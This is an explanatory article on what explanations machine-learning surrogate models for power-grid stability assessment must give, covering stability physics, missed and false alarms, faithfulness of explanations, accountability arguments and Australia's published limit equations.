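# Interpretability requirements for AI in power-system stability assessment

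## Grid stability and the models that predict it

Power-system stability assessment determines in advance whether an electricity grid would keep running after a sudden fault. Grid operators have long done this by simulating the fault on a computer. Machine-learning models trained on the results of such simulations can now predict the outcome in milliseconds, which lets operators check far more faults under far more conditions. However, some of the predictions are wrong, and for most of these models nobody can easily say how a given prediction was produced. Engineers, data scientists and regulators disagree about what explanations such a model must provide before a control room may rely on it, and much of that disagreement depends on how grids fail and how the faster models err.

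The usual definition of stability comes from an IEEE task force. *Definition and Classification of Power System Stability* (Hatziargyriou, Milanovic et al., 2020) defines it as the ability of a grid, from a given starting condition, to return to equilibrium after a physical disturbance, with most of its variables staying within bounds and practically the whole system still connected. A grid may survive the loss of a line at three in the morning but fail after the same loss at the evening peak, so every stability assessment applies to a particular operating state and a particular disturbance.

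### Contingencies and the N-1 rule

A contingency is the sudden loss of a line, generator or other grid element. The basic rule, N-1, is that a grid with N elements in service must survive the loss of any one of them.

No operator can guard against every combination of failures, so reliability standards list the events a system must withstand. Bell's (2026) *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, written for the energy regulator Ofgem, sets out the British list. It includes a fault on any one transmission circuit, the loss of any one generating unit and the largest single loss of power flowing into the system. None of these may lead to unacceptable overloading, voltage or frequency, or to instability. The list also covers a fault on both circuits of a double-circuit overhead line, but for that rarer event the standard allows the loss of up to 1,500 MW of supply.

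If a listed event would break one of these conditions, the operator has to change the state of the grid beforehand, often by paying some generators to produce less and others more. Control rooms therefore use operating limits, which are bounds on a flow, voltage or other quantity that keep the grid secure for the listed contingencies. In Australia, many of these limits are published as linear equations. Tindemans and Cremer (2019), in *The Machine Learning Approach to Dynamic Security Assessment*, describe a trade-off in which a smaller permitted region of operation makes the grid safer but more expensive to run. Events not on the list leave a residual risk, which, as Bell notes, is usually left unexamined in standards and assumed to be small.

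### Frequency stability

Frequency stability is a grid's ability to keep its frequency within limits after generation and demand fall out of balance. The large synchronous generators on a 50 Hz grid all turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency. When a power station trips, demand does not change at once, so the missing energy comes from the rotating machines, which slow down.

The initial rate of fall follows from the energy stored in the rotation, Ek = ½Jω², where J is the combined moment of inertia and ω the speed. A power deficit ΔP drains that store, so Jω·dω/dt = −ΔP. Substituting 2Ek/ω for Jω and converting speed to frequency gives

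rate of fall = f0·ΔP / (2·Ek)

with f0 the nominal frequency. Take a 50 Hz system with 120 GW·s of stored energy that loses 1 GW. The frequency starts to fall at 50 × 1 / (2 × 120), or about 0.21 Hz per second.

These are realistic figures. Britain's system operator, NESO, has kept at least 120 GW·s of inertia on the system (written as GVA.s in official documents). In May 2026 Ofgem approved a reduction to 110 and then 102 in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026), and NESO expects this to save about £96 million a year. At 102 GW·s, the same loss makes the frequency fall by about 0.25 Hz per second. If nothing else responded, the frequency would pass 49.2 Hz, the level British operators try to keep it above in such events, after 3.3 seconds instead of 3.8. At 48.8 Hz, relays begin to disconnect customers automatically.

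In practice, reserves raise their output and some demand falls with the frequency, and the decline stops at the frequency nadir, the lowest frequency reached after a loss of generation. The formula gives only the initial rate of decline. The nadir also depends on how much reserve there is and how quickly it acts. Generators that connect through power electronics do not automatically supply inertia, but batteries can respond very fast, and Bell argues that any store of energy will work if there is enough of it and it acts quickly enough.

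A single fault can also lead to the loss of many generators. On 9 August 2019, a short circuit on a British overhead line caused a voltage dip. Two large generating units failed to ride through it, and many small generators disconnected. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and the event affected over a million customers.

### Voltage stability

Voltage stability is the grid's ability to maintain acceptable voltages after a disturbance and avoid voltage collapse. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage varies by location and depends heavily on reactive power. Reactive power is the part of AC power that flows back and forth between source and load as electric and magnetic fields build up and decay. It does no net work, but it takes up line capacity, and transmitting it lowers the voltage at the far end. Operators therefore try to supply it close to where it is needed,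 using generators, capacitors and similar devices.

The simplest case is a source at voltage E feeding a load through a line of reactance X. If the load draws active power P and reactive power Q, the voltage V at the load satisfies

V² = (E² − 2QX)/2 ± √[(E² − 2QX)²/4 − X²(P² + Q²)]

For a moderate load, the equation has two solutions. The one with the higher voltage is normal operation, and the other combines low voltage with high current. Plotted against P, they form the upper and lower branches of the power-voltage curve, which approach each other as the load grows and meet at a point called the nose. Beyond the nose the equation has no solution, because the line cannot deliver that much power at any voltage. With no reactive load, the nose lies at P = E²/(2X), where the voltage has dropped to 71% of E.

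If the line consists of two identical circuits and one trips, X doubles and the maximum power halves. A load that stood at 60% of the old maximum is now 20% above the new one. The voltage may not collapse immediately, because many loads draw less power when it drops. But transformers then adjust their taps to restore the voltage on the customers' side, and thermostats keep heaters on for longer. Consumption rises again, and the transmission voltage falls step by step over several minutes. The decline is worse if generators reach the limit of their field current, which determines how much reactive power they can supply. Hatziargyriou and colleagues distinguish this slow process from a fast one in which induction motors slow down during a short circuit, fail to regain speed and stall within seconds.

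Reactive power changes the position of the nose. If the load draws reactive power at a power factor of 0.95 (the ratio of active to apparent power), the maximum falls by 28%. If capacitors overcompensate, so that the load end supplies reactive power at the same factor, the maximum rises by 38%, but the voltage at the nose is then 85% of E instead of 71%. A well-compensated grid can therefore be close to collapse while its voltages still look acceptable, so engineers prefer to measure the load margin, which is the further increase in load that would bring the grid to the nose.

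Voltage can also rise uncontrollably. Lightly loaded lines behave like capacitors, producing surplus reactive power that raises the voltage unless other equipment absorbs it. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was the first in Europe to result from overvoltage, according to the official investigation as reported in ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, attributes it to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, and generator disconnections. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the operators' calculations had shown the system to be N-1 secure all that morning. Then plants began to trip on overvoltage, with over 700 MW lost in a single event in the Badajoz region, and each round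 of disconnections drove the voltage higher. The whole peninsula lost power within about a minute and a half.

### Transient stability

Transient stability is the ability of synchronous generators to stay in step after a severe fault. Whether they do is usually decided within a few seconds. In normal operation, the turbine's push on a generator's rotor balances the electrical braking from the grid. A nearby short circuit collapses the voltage, so little electrical power can leave the generator while the turbine keeps pushing. The rotor speeds up and its angle moves ahead of the others. Once the protection has disconnected the faulty line, the generator must return its surplus energy to the grid before the angle passes the point where the braking becomes too weak to hold the rotor. The energy gained depends mostly on where the fault is and how long it lasts, and the energy the generator can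 return depends on the strength of the remaining network.

In 2020 the IEEE task force added two more classes, resonance stability and converter-driven stability, to cover oscillations that involve power electronics. *Suitable Classification of Power System Stability Phenomena*, by Lindner, Abele and colleagues at the four German transmission operators, calls the new classes highly ambiguous and says they provide no solid basis for simplifying models. It does not raise these objections to the three older classes.

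### Simulation and dynamic security assessment

Time-domain simulation solves the grid's differential and algebraic equations step by step after a contingency. The differential equations, dx/dt = f(x, y), govern quantities that take time to change. *Predicting Power-System Dynamic Trajectories with Foundation Models* (Li, Mai and colleagues, 2026) lists among these generator angles and speeds, the states of the generators' voltage and power controllers, and the states of inverter controls. The algebraic equations, 0 = g(x, y), relate these quantities to the network's voltages and currents, which the simulation treats as adjusting instantly. The program applies the fault, solves the network equations, advances x by a small time step and solves the network again. It repeats the last two steps, usually for some seconds of simulated time, and opens circuit breakers where the protection would.

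Engineers choose the level of detail to suit the question. A load-flow calculation skips the dynamics and finds only the new steady state. An RMS simulation follows the dynamics but represents voltages and currents by their magnitude and phase. An electromagnetic-transient (EMT) simulation traces the waveforms themselves and takes much longer. NESO supported its inertia proposal with a simpler model that treats the whole country as one node. Bell accepts this as a first pass but points out that frequency differs from place to place in the seconds after a fault, so relays may trip in one region and not in another. Machine-learning models are judged against simulations, and regulators also ask for evidence that the simulations are accurate. Ofgem turned NESO's proposal down in December 2025 and approved it only after NESO had supplied, among other things, clearer evidence that its simulations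 matched reality.

Dynamic security assessment is the repeated check of whether the present or expected operating state would remain stable after each listed contingency. Operators run it on a cycle of minutes:

- ERCOT, the Texas operator, repeats its online assessment every ten minutes, as Madam (2025), in *Online Stability Assessment at ERCOT*, describes. The voltage tool dates from 2004, and the transient-stability tool with models of inverter-based plant from November 2024.
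- Slides from FERC (2020), the US federal energy regulator, put the cycle for voltage stability at about six minutes at MISO, which runs much of the Midwestern grid.
- At BC Hydro in Canada, according to other FERC (2020) slides, the assessment refreshes every four minutes the tables that determine which generators to trip after a fault.

The difficulty is the number of cases. Tindemans and Cremer estimate that a detailed simulation takes about a minute, and they describe a study of the French grid operator's methods that used a supercomputer to cover 10,000 operating points and 1,980 contingencies. Simulating all 19.8 million pairs at a minute each would take a single processor core almost 38 years.

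Inverter-based generation (wind, solar and batteries, which connect through power electronics) adds to the work of stability assessment. Its output follows the weather, so the grid passes through a wider range of operating states; in March 2025 wind and solar reached about 76% of the ERCOT total. Much of it is far from cities, and the long-distance transfers have led ERCOT to impose more and more stability limits, each of which has to be calculated. *Permutation-Equivariant Learning for Dynamic Security Assessment of Power System Frequency Response* (Zelaya-Arrazabal, Martinez-Lizana and colleagues, 2025) observes that falling inertia has brought frequency into assessments that used to concentrate on rotor angle and voltage. Each case may also take longer, because inverter controls act within microseconds to milliseconds, which RMS simulation cannot fully capture, and the more detailed electromagnetic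 transient (EMT) simulation is slow. *Online Dynamic Security Assessment (DSA) Based on EMT Simulations*, a presentation by Stepanov from a software vendor, reports that simulating ten seconds of the Chilean grid in EMT detail for one contingency takes 125 minutes on one core and 12 minutes on eight.

### How a surrogate model is built

A surrogate model is trained on simulation results to predict stability without running the simulation. *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model* (Arowolo, Yang and Cremer, 2026) describes the whole procedure for a standard test grid with 68 buses, the nodes where lines, generators and loads meet.

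They first sampled 120,000 operating states for each of 22 contingencies. They varied the loads by up to 50% either way, with realistic correlation between them, and adjusted the generators so that every state obeyed the network equations. They then simulated each state for ten seconds, applying a short circuit at one bus and clearing it after 0.1 seconds by tripping a line. They labeled a state "stable" if no two generators drifted more than 360 degrees apart. They estimated that generating the full set takes about 147 hours of processor time. They trained a classifier to predict the label from the active power, reactive power, voltage magnitude and voltage angle at each bus before the fault, 272 numbers in all, and tested it on 12,000 separate states.

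Other surrogates differ in what they predict. The one from Zelaya-Arrazabal and colleagues predicts the frequency nadir and its timing, and the one from Li and colleagues predicts the whole course of the disturbance from its first moments.

Choosing which states to simulate matters as much as choosing the algorithm. Tindemans and Cremer note that sampling from all imaginable states yields many that would never occur, while historical records may contain too few dangerous ones. They favour concentrating simulations where an early version of the model gives uncertain predictions. This approach reached the same error with a quarter of the simulations on a 118-bus test grid.

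A surrogate's accuracy also depends on the contingencies and the network in its training data. The usual practice is to train one classifier per contingency, and its error has no theoretical bound if the fault location or the network changes. Arowolo and colleagues reduce the training work with a single pretrained model that needs only 120 labelled examples per contingency, but its accuracy still drops sharply for faults at buses absent from the data. Operators have been slow to adopt such tools. Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Machine Learning*, surveyed nearly 800 papers on one family of methods and listed limited real-world deployment among the open problems.

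### Missed alarms and false alarms

A surrogate that classifies states can err in two ways. A false alarm is a stable case that the model calls unstable, and its price is some unnecessary redispatch or an unnecessary simulation. A missed alarm is an unstable case that the model calls stable. The operator then does nothing, and if the contingency occurs, the result may be a blackout. (The statistical terms are treacherous here. Arowolo and colleagues count "secure" as the positive class, so their false positives are missed alarms; in a paper with the opposite convention they would be false alarms.)

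The difference in cost should affect when the model raises an alarm. If p is the probability that a state is unstable, raising the alarm has the lower expected cost whenever p times the cost of a missed alarm exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a false one. If a missed alarm costs a hundred times as much as a false one, the model should raise an alarm at any probability above about 1%. This rule works only if the probabilities are reliable, and Tindemans and Cremer warn that the raw scores of most classifiers are not reliable probabilities.

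Plain accuracy ignores the difference altogether, and it misleads most when unstable cases are rare. In one of the 22 contingencies that Arowolo and colleagues studied, only about 1% of states were unstable. An older multi-label classifier caught 3.1% of them and the new pretrained model 58.9%. Converted into approximate counts for 12,000 test states, 120 of them unstable, their published scores look like this:

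| | Unstable, caught | Unstable, missed alarm | Stable, false alarm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "stable" every time | 0 | 120 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Multi-label classifier | 4 | 116 | fewer than 10 | 99.0% |
| Pretrained model | 71 | 49 | about 10 | 99.5% |

The multi-label classifier is 99% accurate but practically useless, since a rule that calls every state stable does as well. Training weighted every error equally, and with 99 stable states for each unstable one, the easiest way to reduce the total error was to neglect the unstable class. The problem shows up in balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on stable and unstable cases, which is about 52% for this classifier and about 79% for the pretrained model. Even the pretrained model misses two in five unstable states, and an operator cannot tell from a test score whether a particular "stable" prediction is one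 of those misses. This is one reason engineers also ask for an explanation.

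## What engineers and data scientists mean by an explanation

"Explanation" and "interpretability" have no settled meaning in machine learning. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to put things in terms a person can understand, but this definition doesn't specify what is being explained or who has to understand it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that authors often called their models interpretable without defining the word, and concluded that it refers to several distinct ideas. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined. The differences matter in a control room because a model can be interpretable in one of these senses but not in the others.

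Suppose the largest generator on a 50 Hz grid is producing 1.2 GW, and the frequency must stay above 49.2 Hz if that generator trips. A surrogate model takes in a few hundred measurements, predicts that the frequency would fall to 49.0 Hz after a trip, and raises an alarm.

A simplified calculation gives the physical side of the case. Let the remaining machines store Ek = 120 GW·s, and let reserves add power at a steady rate r = 0.15 GW per second. The reserves cover the deficit ΔP after ΔP/r, or 8 seconds, and the frequency then stops falling. Over those 8 seconds the deficit averages half its initial value, so

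drop = f0·ΔP² / (4·Ek·r) = 50 × 1.2² / (4 × 120 × 0.15) = 1.0 Hz

The nadir is therefore 49.0 Hz, and the formula shows that it is this low because the unit is large, the stored energy is low and the reserve is slow. The surrogate produced the same number but may have calculated it quite differently.

### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

A readable model, usually called "inherently interpretable" in the literature, is one whose own workings a person can follow. The nadir formula is an example. A surrogate could take a similar form, such as a short rule that raises the alarm when the largest unit exceeds one threshold and the stored energy is below another.

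Lipton distinguishes three ways a model can be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, decomposable if each input and parameter has its own meaning, and algorithmically transparent if people understand how the training procedure behaves, for instance that it always converges to a single solution. The nadir formula is both simulatable and decomposable. A weighted sum of 5,000 bus measurements may be decomposable, but nobody could work through it in reasonable time. This is one reason Lipton denies that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks.

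A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied after an opaque model is trained. The method might rank the inputs that lowered the predicted nadir, or fit a simple formula to the model's behaviour near this operating state. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that such an explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know which cases those are. Rudin therefore wants readable models wherever the stakes are high. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that post-hoc methods can be justified for scientific uses, even where a complete and literally true account of the model is not possible.

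Whether grid operators can follow Rudin's advice depends partly on how much accuracy they would lose. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with meaningful features. She cites a project that predicted electrical failures across New York City from records that included cable accounts from the 1890s. The algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and the significant gains came from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about its origin. But predicting equipment failures from records is a different task from predicting a grid's dynamics. *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists the heavy loss of accuracy among the unsolved problems in its field.

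Power-systems reviews use the same division into readable models and post-hoc methods, but they define readable models broadly. *Artificial Intelligence and Interpretability for Stability Assessment of Modern Power Systems* (2026), a review in *Energies*, counts random forests and attention mechanisms as inherently interpretable. (Five of its authors work for a research institute of State Grid, the Chinese grid company.) A random forest combines the results of many decision trees, and the review concedes that the reasoning becomes hard to follow when there are many trees. An attention mechanism gives some inputs more weight than others, so the weights show which inputs the network emphasizes. Rudin illustrates the weakness of this with attention maps for one photograph of a dog, in which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

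Engineers can also build grid equations or physical constraints into the model. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025) calls this interpretability through structure rather than explanation, and finds that research on grid protection has left both approaches largely unexplored.

### Explaining the model and explaining the grid

Explaining the model means identifying which inputs and computations produced its output, while explaining the grid means describing the physical mechanism that makes it stable or unstable. Rudin points out that "explanation" in machine learning normally refers to how a model works, not how the world works.

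A correct explanation of the model can easily be a wrong explanation of the grid. Solar plants often displace synchronous generators around midday, so high solar output tends to coincide with low stored energy. A surrogate that receives solar output but no measure of stored energy may learn to predict a lower nadir when solar output is high. "High solar output lowered the prediction" is then a correct explanation of the model. But if the operator connects spinning machines that raise the stored energy from 120 to 150 GW·s, the frequency drop shrinks to 0.8 Hz and the grid just meets its limit, while the surrogate's prediction does not change. If the operator instead cuts solar output and imports the missing power through a DC cable, the predicted nadir rises even though the grid is no safer.

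Lipton retells a well-known case from medicine in which a model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. Grid records could cause the same error. If operators buy extra reserve whenever the largest unit runs at high output, a model trained on those records could learn to associate that high output with a safe frequency nadir.

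Research on grids often moves from explaining the model to explaining the grid without acknowledging the change. *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) observes that authors tend to read inputs with high scores as critical components of the system because changing them alters the model's output. That effect is evidence about the model rather than the grid. *From Black Box to Decision Support* (2026), which tests a security-assessment method on grids of 68 and 127 buses, likewise describes its explanations as identifying the physical parameters that drive instability. A more cautious approach treats the explanation of the model as a hypothesis about the grid. A conference paper by Sadric et al. (2026) proposes that explanations can reduce the search space for physics-based validation, which is then used to establish the mechanism.

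### Five standards for an explanation

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the model's computation. An explanation can reproduce the model's outputs without being faithful. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history in the data. Similarly, in the solar example, a post-hoc formula that uses stored energy could reproduce the surrogate's predictions well, although the surrogate never received stored energy as an input.

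An engineer would probably believe that formula, because low stored energy is a textbook cause of a deep nadir. The formula is plausible, meaning convincing to people, but unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language processing, suggests that this combination may be the worst case. Faithfulness is also hard to establish, because nobody can directly observe a model's decision process as a chain of reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers rely on indirect measures whose conclusions vary between tasks and models, and describes validation as an open problem.

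Physical consistency means agreement with what engineers know about the grid. For example, more stored energy should never make the predicted nadir deeper if everything else is equal. Wang and colleagues complain that the rules existing methods extract from neural networks differ widely from accepted power-system knowledge, so they build in relationships from a simple grid of two machines and three buses. A physically consistent explanation is not necessarily faithful to the model. If a faithful explanation looks physically absurd, it has exposed a fault in the model, and a developer who switches to a method with more sensible-looking explanations conceals that fault. Lipton warns that people who optimise explanations to satisfy subjective demands may end up with misleading but plausible ones.

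An operator also needs an explanation that points to something they can change. "Demand is low tonight" may be true and faithful but still not help. According to the nadir formula, the operator could keep the frequency above 49.2 Hz either by turning the largest unit down from 1.2 to about 1.07 GW or by using reserves that respond at 0.19 GW per second. Such advice is sound only if the change works on the real grid as well as in the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim list this as a separate property, causality.

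Traceability for an audit is the ability to reconstruct afterwards which data, model version and alarm threshold produced a given output. It depends on record-keeping and hardly at all on the type of model. An opaque network is traceable if the company keeps its inputs and can run it again, but no model, even a readable rule, is traceable if nobody saved the measurements. Records matter more when a model has many inputs. COMPAS uses over 130 factors, and Rudin calculates that if 1% of the entries contained typing errors, more than half of all surveys would have at least one. The surrogate that Arowolo and colleagues tested reads 272 numbers, so at the same error rate about 94% of its snapshots would contain a wrong value if errors were independent. Most of these errors would not change the verdict, but an auditor can check whether one did only by correcting the data and repeating the prediction.

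### Who asks for an explanation

The same alarm raises different questions for different people:

| User | Question about the predicted breach | Time available | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | Is this alarm real, and what should I change before the unit trips? | Minutes | The main physical cause and a feasible action |
| Engineer who sets limits | How does the nadir depend on unit size, stored energy and reserve in general? | Days to months | A relationship that holds on the grid across many states |
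| Auditor after an event | What did the operator know, and was it reasonable to act on it? | Weeks to months | Saved inputs and outputs, and the test results for that version of the model |
| Data scientist | Why does the model predict 49.0 Hz when simulation gives 49.3? | Hours to days | A faithful account of the computation, however odd it looks |

Doshi-Velez and Kim expect the explanation a user needs to depend on the user's time and expertise, among other factors, and on whether the user wants to understand one decision or a general pattern. Engineers who set stability limits want the general pattern. *Using SHAP Values and Machine Learning to Understand Trends in the Transient Stability Limit* (2023) looks for such patterns, while most control-room tools have to deal with one system state at a time.

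The psychology of everyday explanation is a useful guide to what an operator needs. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed over 250 social science publications and found that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. An operator who asks why the grid would breach its limit now, when it was safe an hour ago, may need to hear that a gas plant has shut down and its stored energy is no longer available. If the comparison is with the same hour yesterday, the answer may be that the largest unit is running at higher output. People also expect one or two causes rather than a complete list, and they find causes more satisfying than probabilities. A data scientist looking for a fault needs a fuller account, because the fault may lie in details that a short explanation omits.

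These expectations rest more on reasoning about users than on findings about grid operators. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) complains that machine-learning researchers invoke stakeholders' demands but seldom ask stakeholders what they want. The *Energies* review, for example, says that explanations let operators judge the credibility and urgency of a warning and take control actions with more confidence, but it cites no study of operators. *A Four-Dimensional Analysis of Explainable AI in Energy Forecasting* (Arabzadeh and Frank, 2025) reviewed 50 studies and found that systematic evaluation of explanation quality remains limited.

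### The argument from accountability

The usual argument for requiring explanations on the grid is accountability. Machlev, Heistrene and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques for energy and power systems* that the field requires a high level of accountability, so experts find it hard to trust and justify recommendations from models they cannot understand. The full argument has three premises.

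1. Operators are accountable for what they do with the grid.
2. Accountable people must be able to give reasons for their actions.
3. The output of an opaque model is not a reason.

An operator who reduces the output of the largest unit solely because an opaque model raised an alarm cannot properly account for the decision, so the model must come with an explanation.

Operators share accountability with others, including the grid company that chooses their tools and writes the procedures for using them. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues against the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen that developers can be responsible for what their systems do even when those systems are opaque. If Peters is right, "I followed the approved procedure" may be a complete answer from the operator, and the engineers who approved the model would face the harder questions. The engineers would still have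 to give reasons, but these would concern the model's performance over many grid states, and an explanation of a single alarm would add little.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), challenges the idea that accountability requires explanation. Krishnan treats interpretability as one possible means to ends such as justification, and argues that people can use algorithms responsibly without it. The operator's reason for acting could simply be the model's record, for instance that it caught 995 of 1,000 breaches in tests on similar states. Grote discusses this approach for medical models, as reliabilism, in *The Allure of Simplicity*.

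A model's test record supports predictions only for states that resemble the tests. *Closing the Loop* (Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues, 2022) stresses that a statistical test does not show how a model will behave at points it has not seen, and that a good score can lead users to trust the model too much. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish uncertainty, which people can quantify, from incompleteness, where the problem as posed leaves something out. An error of 0.05 Hz in the predicted frequency nadir is uncertainty. In Britain in August 2019, many small generators disconnected after a fault. A surrogate trained on simulations without that behaviour would be incomplete, but its test scores would look excellent because the test cases would lack the behaviour too. Even a list of the model's inputs and training assumptions could reveal such a gap. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*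 (Kästner and Crook, 2024) goes further and argues that safety requires understanding how a trained system works as a whole.

Another objection is that human experts are opaque too. An experienced operator who thinks the reserve looks thin cannot describe the brain processes behind that judgement. Lipton replies that people still explain their actions by drawing on robust knowledge of how the world works. The operator would say that the unit is large and the reserve is slow. I think this reply succeeds only by changing what the argument demands, because the operator's answer explains the grid. A faithful account of a neural network's computation would not be that kind of reason. In *Against Interpretability*, a summary of Krishnan's paper, Pedeferri (2021) compares giving such an account to answering a question with a report on one's firing neurons.

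Savulescu, Babic and Cohen take the stricter view that an effective explanation should give the motivating reason, which is the reason the agent actually acted on. They hold that post-hoc methods give at most a reason that would justify the action. This distinction matters a great deal when the model itself makes the decision. When an operator decides, the relevant motivating reason is the operator's, and a sound physical account of the predicted breach can provide it.

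The strongest objection to the claim that an opaque output is not a reason is that engineers already act on the results of tools they cannot follow. No operator could work through the thousands of equations in a time-domain simulation, yet "the simulation gave 49.0 Hz" is an acceptable reason for turning down a generator. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider explanations unnecessary for systems validated by long study and real use, such as aircraft collision avoidance. Stiasny and colleagues expect trust in grid models to grow in the same way, as people test and prove them over time.

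Defenders of the argument can reply that engineers can inspect a simulator's equations and trace its errors. Suppose the generator does trip, and the frequency falls to 48.9 Hz instead of the simulated 49.0. Engineers can compare each power station's recorded response with the simulated one, find that one station's reserve acted late, and correct that station's parameters, which improves every later simulation. If a neural network makes the same error, its developers have no weight for that station to correct. They can retrain the network on new cases, but they cannot easily tell what else the retraining has changed.

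This difference is real, but it is one of degree. The *Energies* review notes that physics-based models also err, because they do not fully match real conditions. Manufacturers often supply inverter models as compiled code, which a grid company can run but not read, and Rudin counts proprietary functions as black boxes too. The reply also requires only that some engineer can trace the errors, so it does not show that the operator at the desk needs an explanation of each prediction. An operator who doubts the alarm can have that case simulated in about a minute. Formal guarantees are another possible substitute for explanations, and *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) proposes them as a way to win operators' trust.

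Simulation works less well as a check on the surrogate's "secure" verdicts. Companies want surrogates because they cannot simulate every case, so they will leave most of these verdicts unchecked. A missed alarm is a wrong "secure" verdict, and an operator has little reason to ask for an explanation when no alarm sounds. Explanations on request therefore protect operators mainly against false alarms. Protection against missed alarms depends on what engineers have established about the model before operators use it.

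## Published limit equations in Australia

Australia's main electricity market relies on limit equations, which are readable formulas that give an operating limit as a weighted sum of measured grid quantities. Anyone can look up the coefficients. Engineers fit the equations to simulation results, which makes them simple surrogate models. Like any other surrogate, they can lead to missed alarms, when the limit is too high, or false alarms, when it is too low.

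*Victorian Transfer Limit Advice* (2024), published by the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), lists the limit equations for power flowing into, out of and within the state of Victoria when all lines are in service. AEMO covers line outages in companion documents such as *Victorian Transfer Limit Advice* (2025) for outages. VicGrid, a state body, has since taken over the Victorian equations, and the coefficients below are the ones AEMO published in July 2024.

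### From simulations to a dispatch constraint

Engineers first set up many operating cases in a grid simulator, varying demand, the generators in service, transfers between states and the equipment that supplies reactive power.

For each case, a program then runs a binary search for the highest transfer at which the grid would survive the contingency. If the grid is stable at 400 MW and unstable at 800 MW, the program tries 600 MW next and keeps halving the gap, which shrinks to about 6 MW after six runs. For transient stability, each run simulates a short circuit between two phases and the ground at the most critical location. For voltage stability, each run is a load-flow calculation. The National Electricity Rules require voltages after the contingency to stay within 10% of nominal. Each bus must also keep a reactive power margin above 1% of its fault level, a measure of how strongly the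 network would feed a short circuit there.

The third step is to fit a linear regression to these limits. *Confidence Levels, Offsets & Operating Margins* (Blake, 2010) sets out AEMO's policy for cases far from the fitted equation. Engineers recheck the data, try a squared term or look for a variable they left out. To find a missing variable, they often study how the grid lost stability in those cases and simulate more of them. Once the fit is close enough, they subtract an offset to make the equation conservative.

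AEMO then converts the limit equation into a constraint for its dispatch engine, the program that sets the output of power stations every five minutes. Quantities the engine can control, such as generator outputs and flows between states, go on the left-hand side. Demand, voltages and equipment status go on the right, where they add up to a single number for the next interval. *Inter-Jurisdictional Review of Limit Advice and Constraint Equation Development and Assessment* (Bryant, 2025) compared Australia with Ireland, California, Texas and New Zealand, and found that operators in all five simulate the grid to locate the edge of the secure region and then describe that edge with linear equations.

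### The Victoria to South Australia limit

One of the shortest Victorian equations, which AEMO calls V^S_HYCP, limits the power sent to South Australia through Heywood, in the west of the state. It is meant to prevent voltage collapse around Heywood if a fault causes the loss of one of the 500 kV circuits between Moorabool and Heywood. The equation uses four measured quantities, two of which describe the large aluminium smelter at Portland. The coefficients in this table are AEMO's, but the grid values are invented.

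| Quantity | Coefficient | Example value | Contribution to the limit (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | | | −3,998 |
| Heywood capacitor (1 if in service) | 130.9 | 1 | +131 |
| Smelter active power (negative when consuming) | 0.3551 | −450 MW | −160 |
| Smelter reactive power (negative when consuming) | 0.749 | −100 MVAr | −75 |
| Voltage at Moorabool | 9.928 | 500 kV | +4,964 |
| Offset for 95% confidence | | | −45 |
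| **Highest permitted transfer** | | | **817** |

If the voltage at Moorabool falls by 5 kV, the limit drops by 5 × 9.928, or about 50 MW. If the Heywood capacitor goes out of service, the limit drops by 131 MW. An operator can find out exactly why the limit fell from 817 MW to 767 MW over the past hour by comparing the values of the equation's terms at the two times. This explanation is completely faithful because it uses the same equation that sets the limit.

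The signs also agree with the physics of voltage stability. A capacitor raises the limit because it supplies reactive power close to where the grid needs it. The smelter and South Australia share what the remaining circuit can deliver, so the smelter's load lowers the limit. Each megavar it draws lowers the limit by 0.75 MW, about twice as much as each megawatt does, which makes sense because reactive power is hard to send over a distance.

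The voltage coefficient is harder to interpret because voltage at Moorabool partly reflects other conditions. Both generators and capacitors can raise it, but a capacitor's support weakens as the voltage drops, while a generator can hold its support until it reaches its field current limit. An extra 5 kV from capacitors therefore probably helps less in an emergency than the same increase from generators, but the equation adds 50 MW in either case.

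The intercept has no physical meaning, since it corresponds to a grid with zero voltage at Moorabool. It only positions the line correctly over the range that engineers simulated. AEMO gives 450 to 550 kV as typical values for this voltage. Across that range, the limit in the example would run from 321 to 1,313 MW, and the formula does not show where it stops being reliable.

An equation can also become less reliable as it ages. AEMO normally reviews its Victorian equations from scratch every four to five years, and makes smaller updates when generators, lines or control schemes change. As of July 2024, the last major update to this equation was in March 2016.

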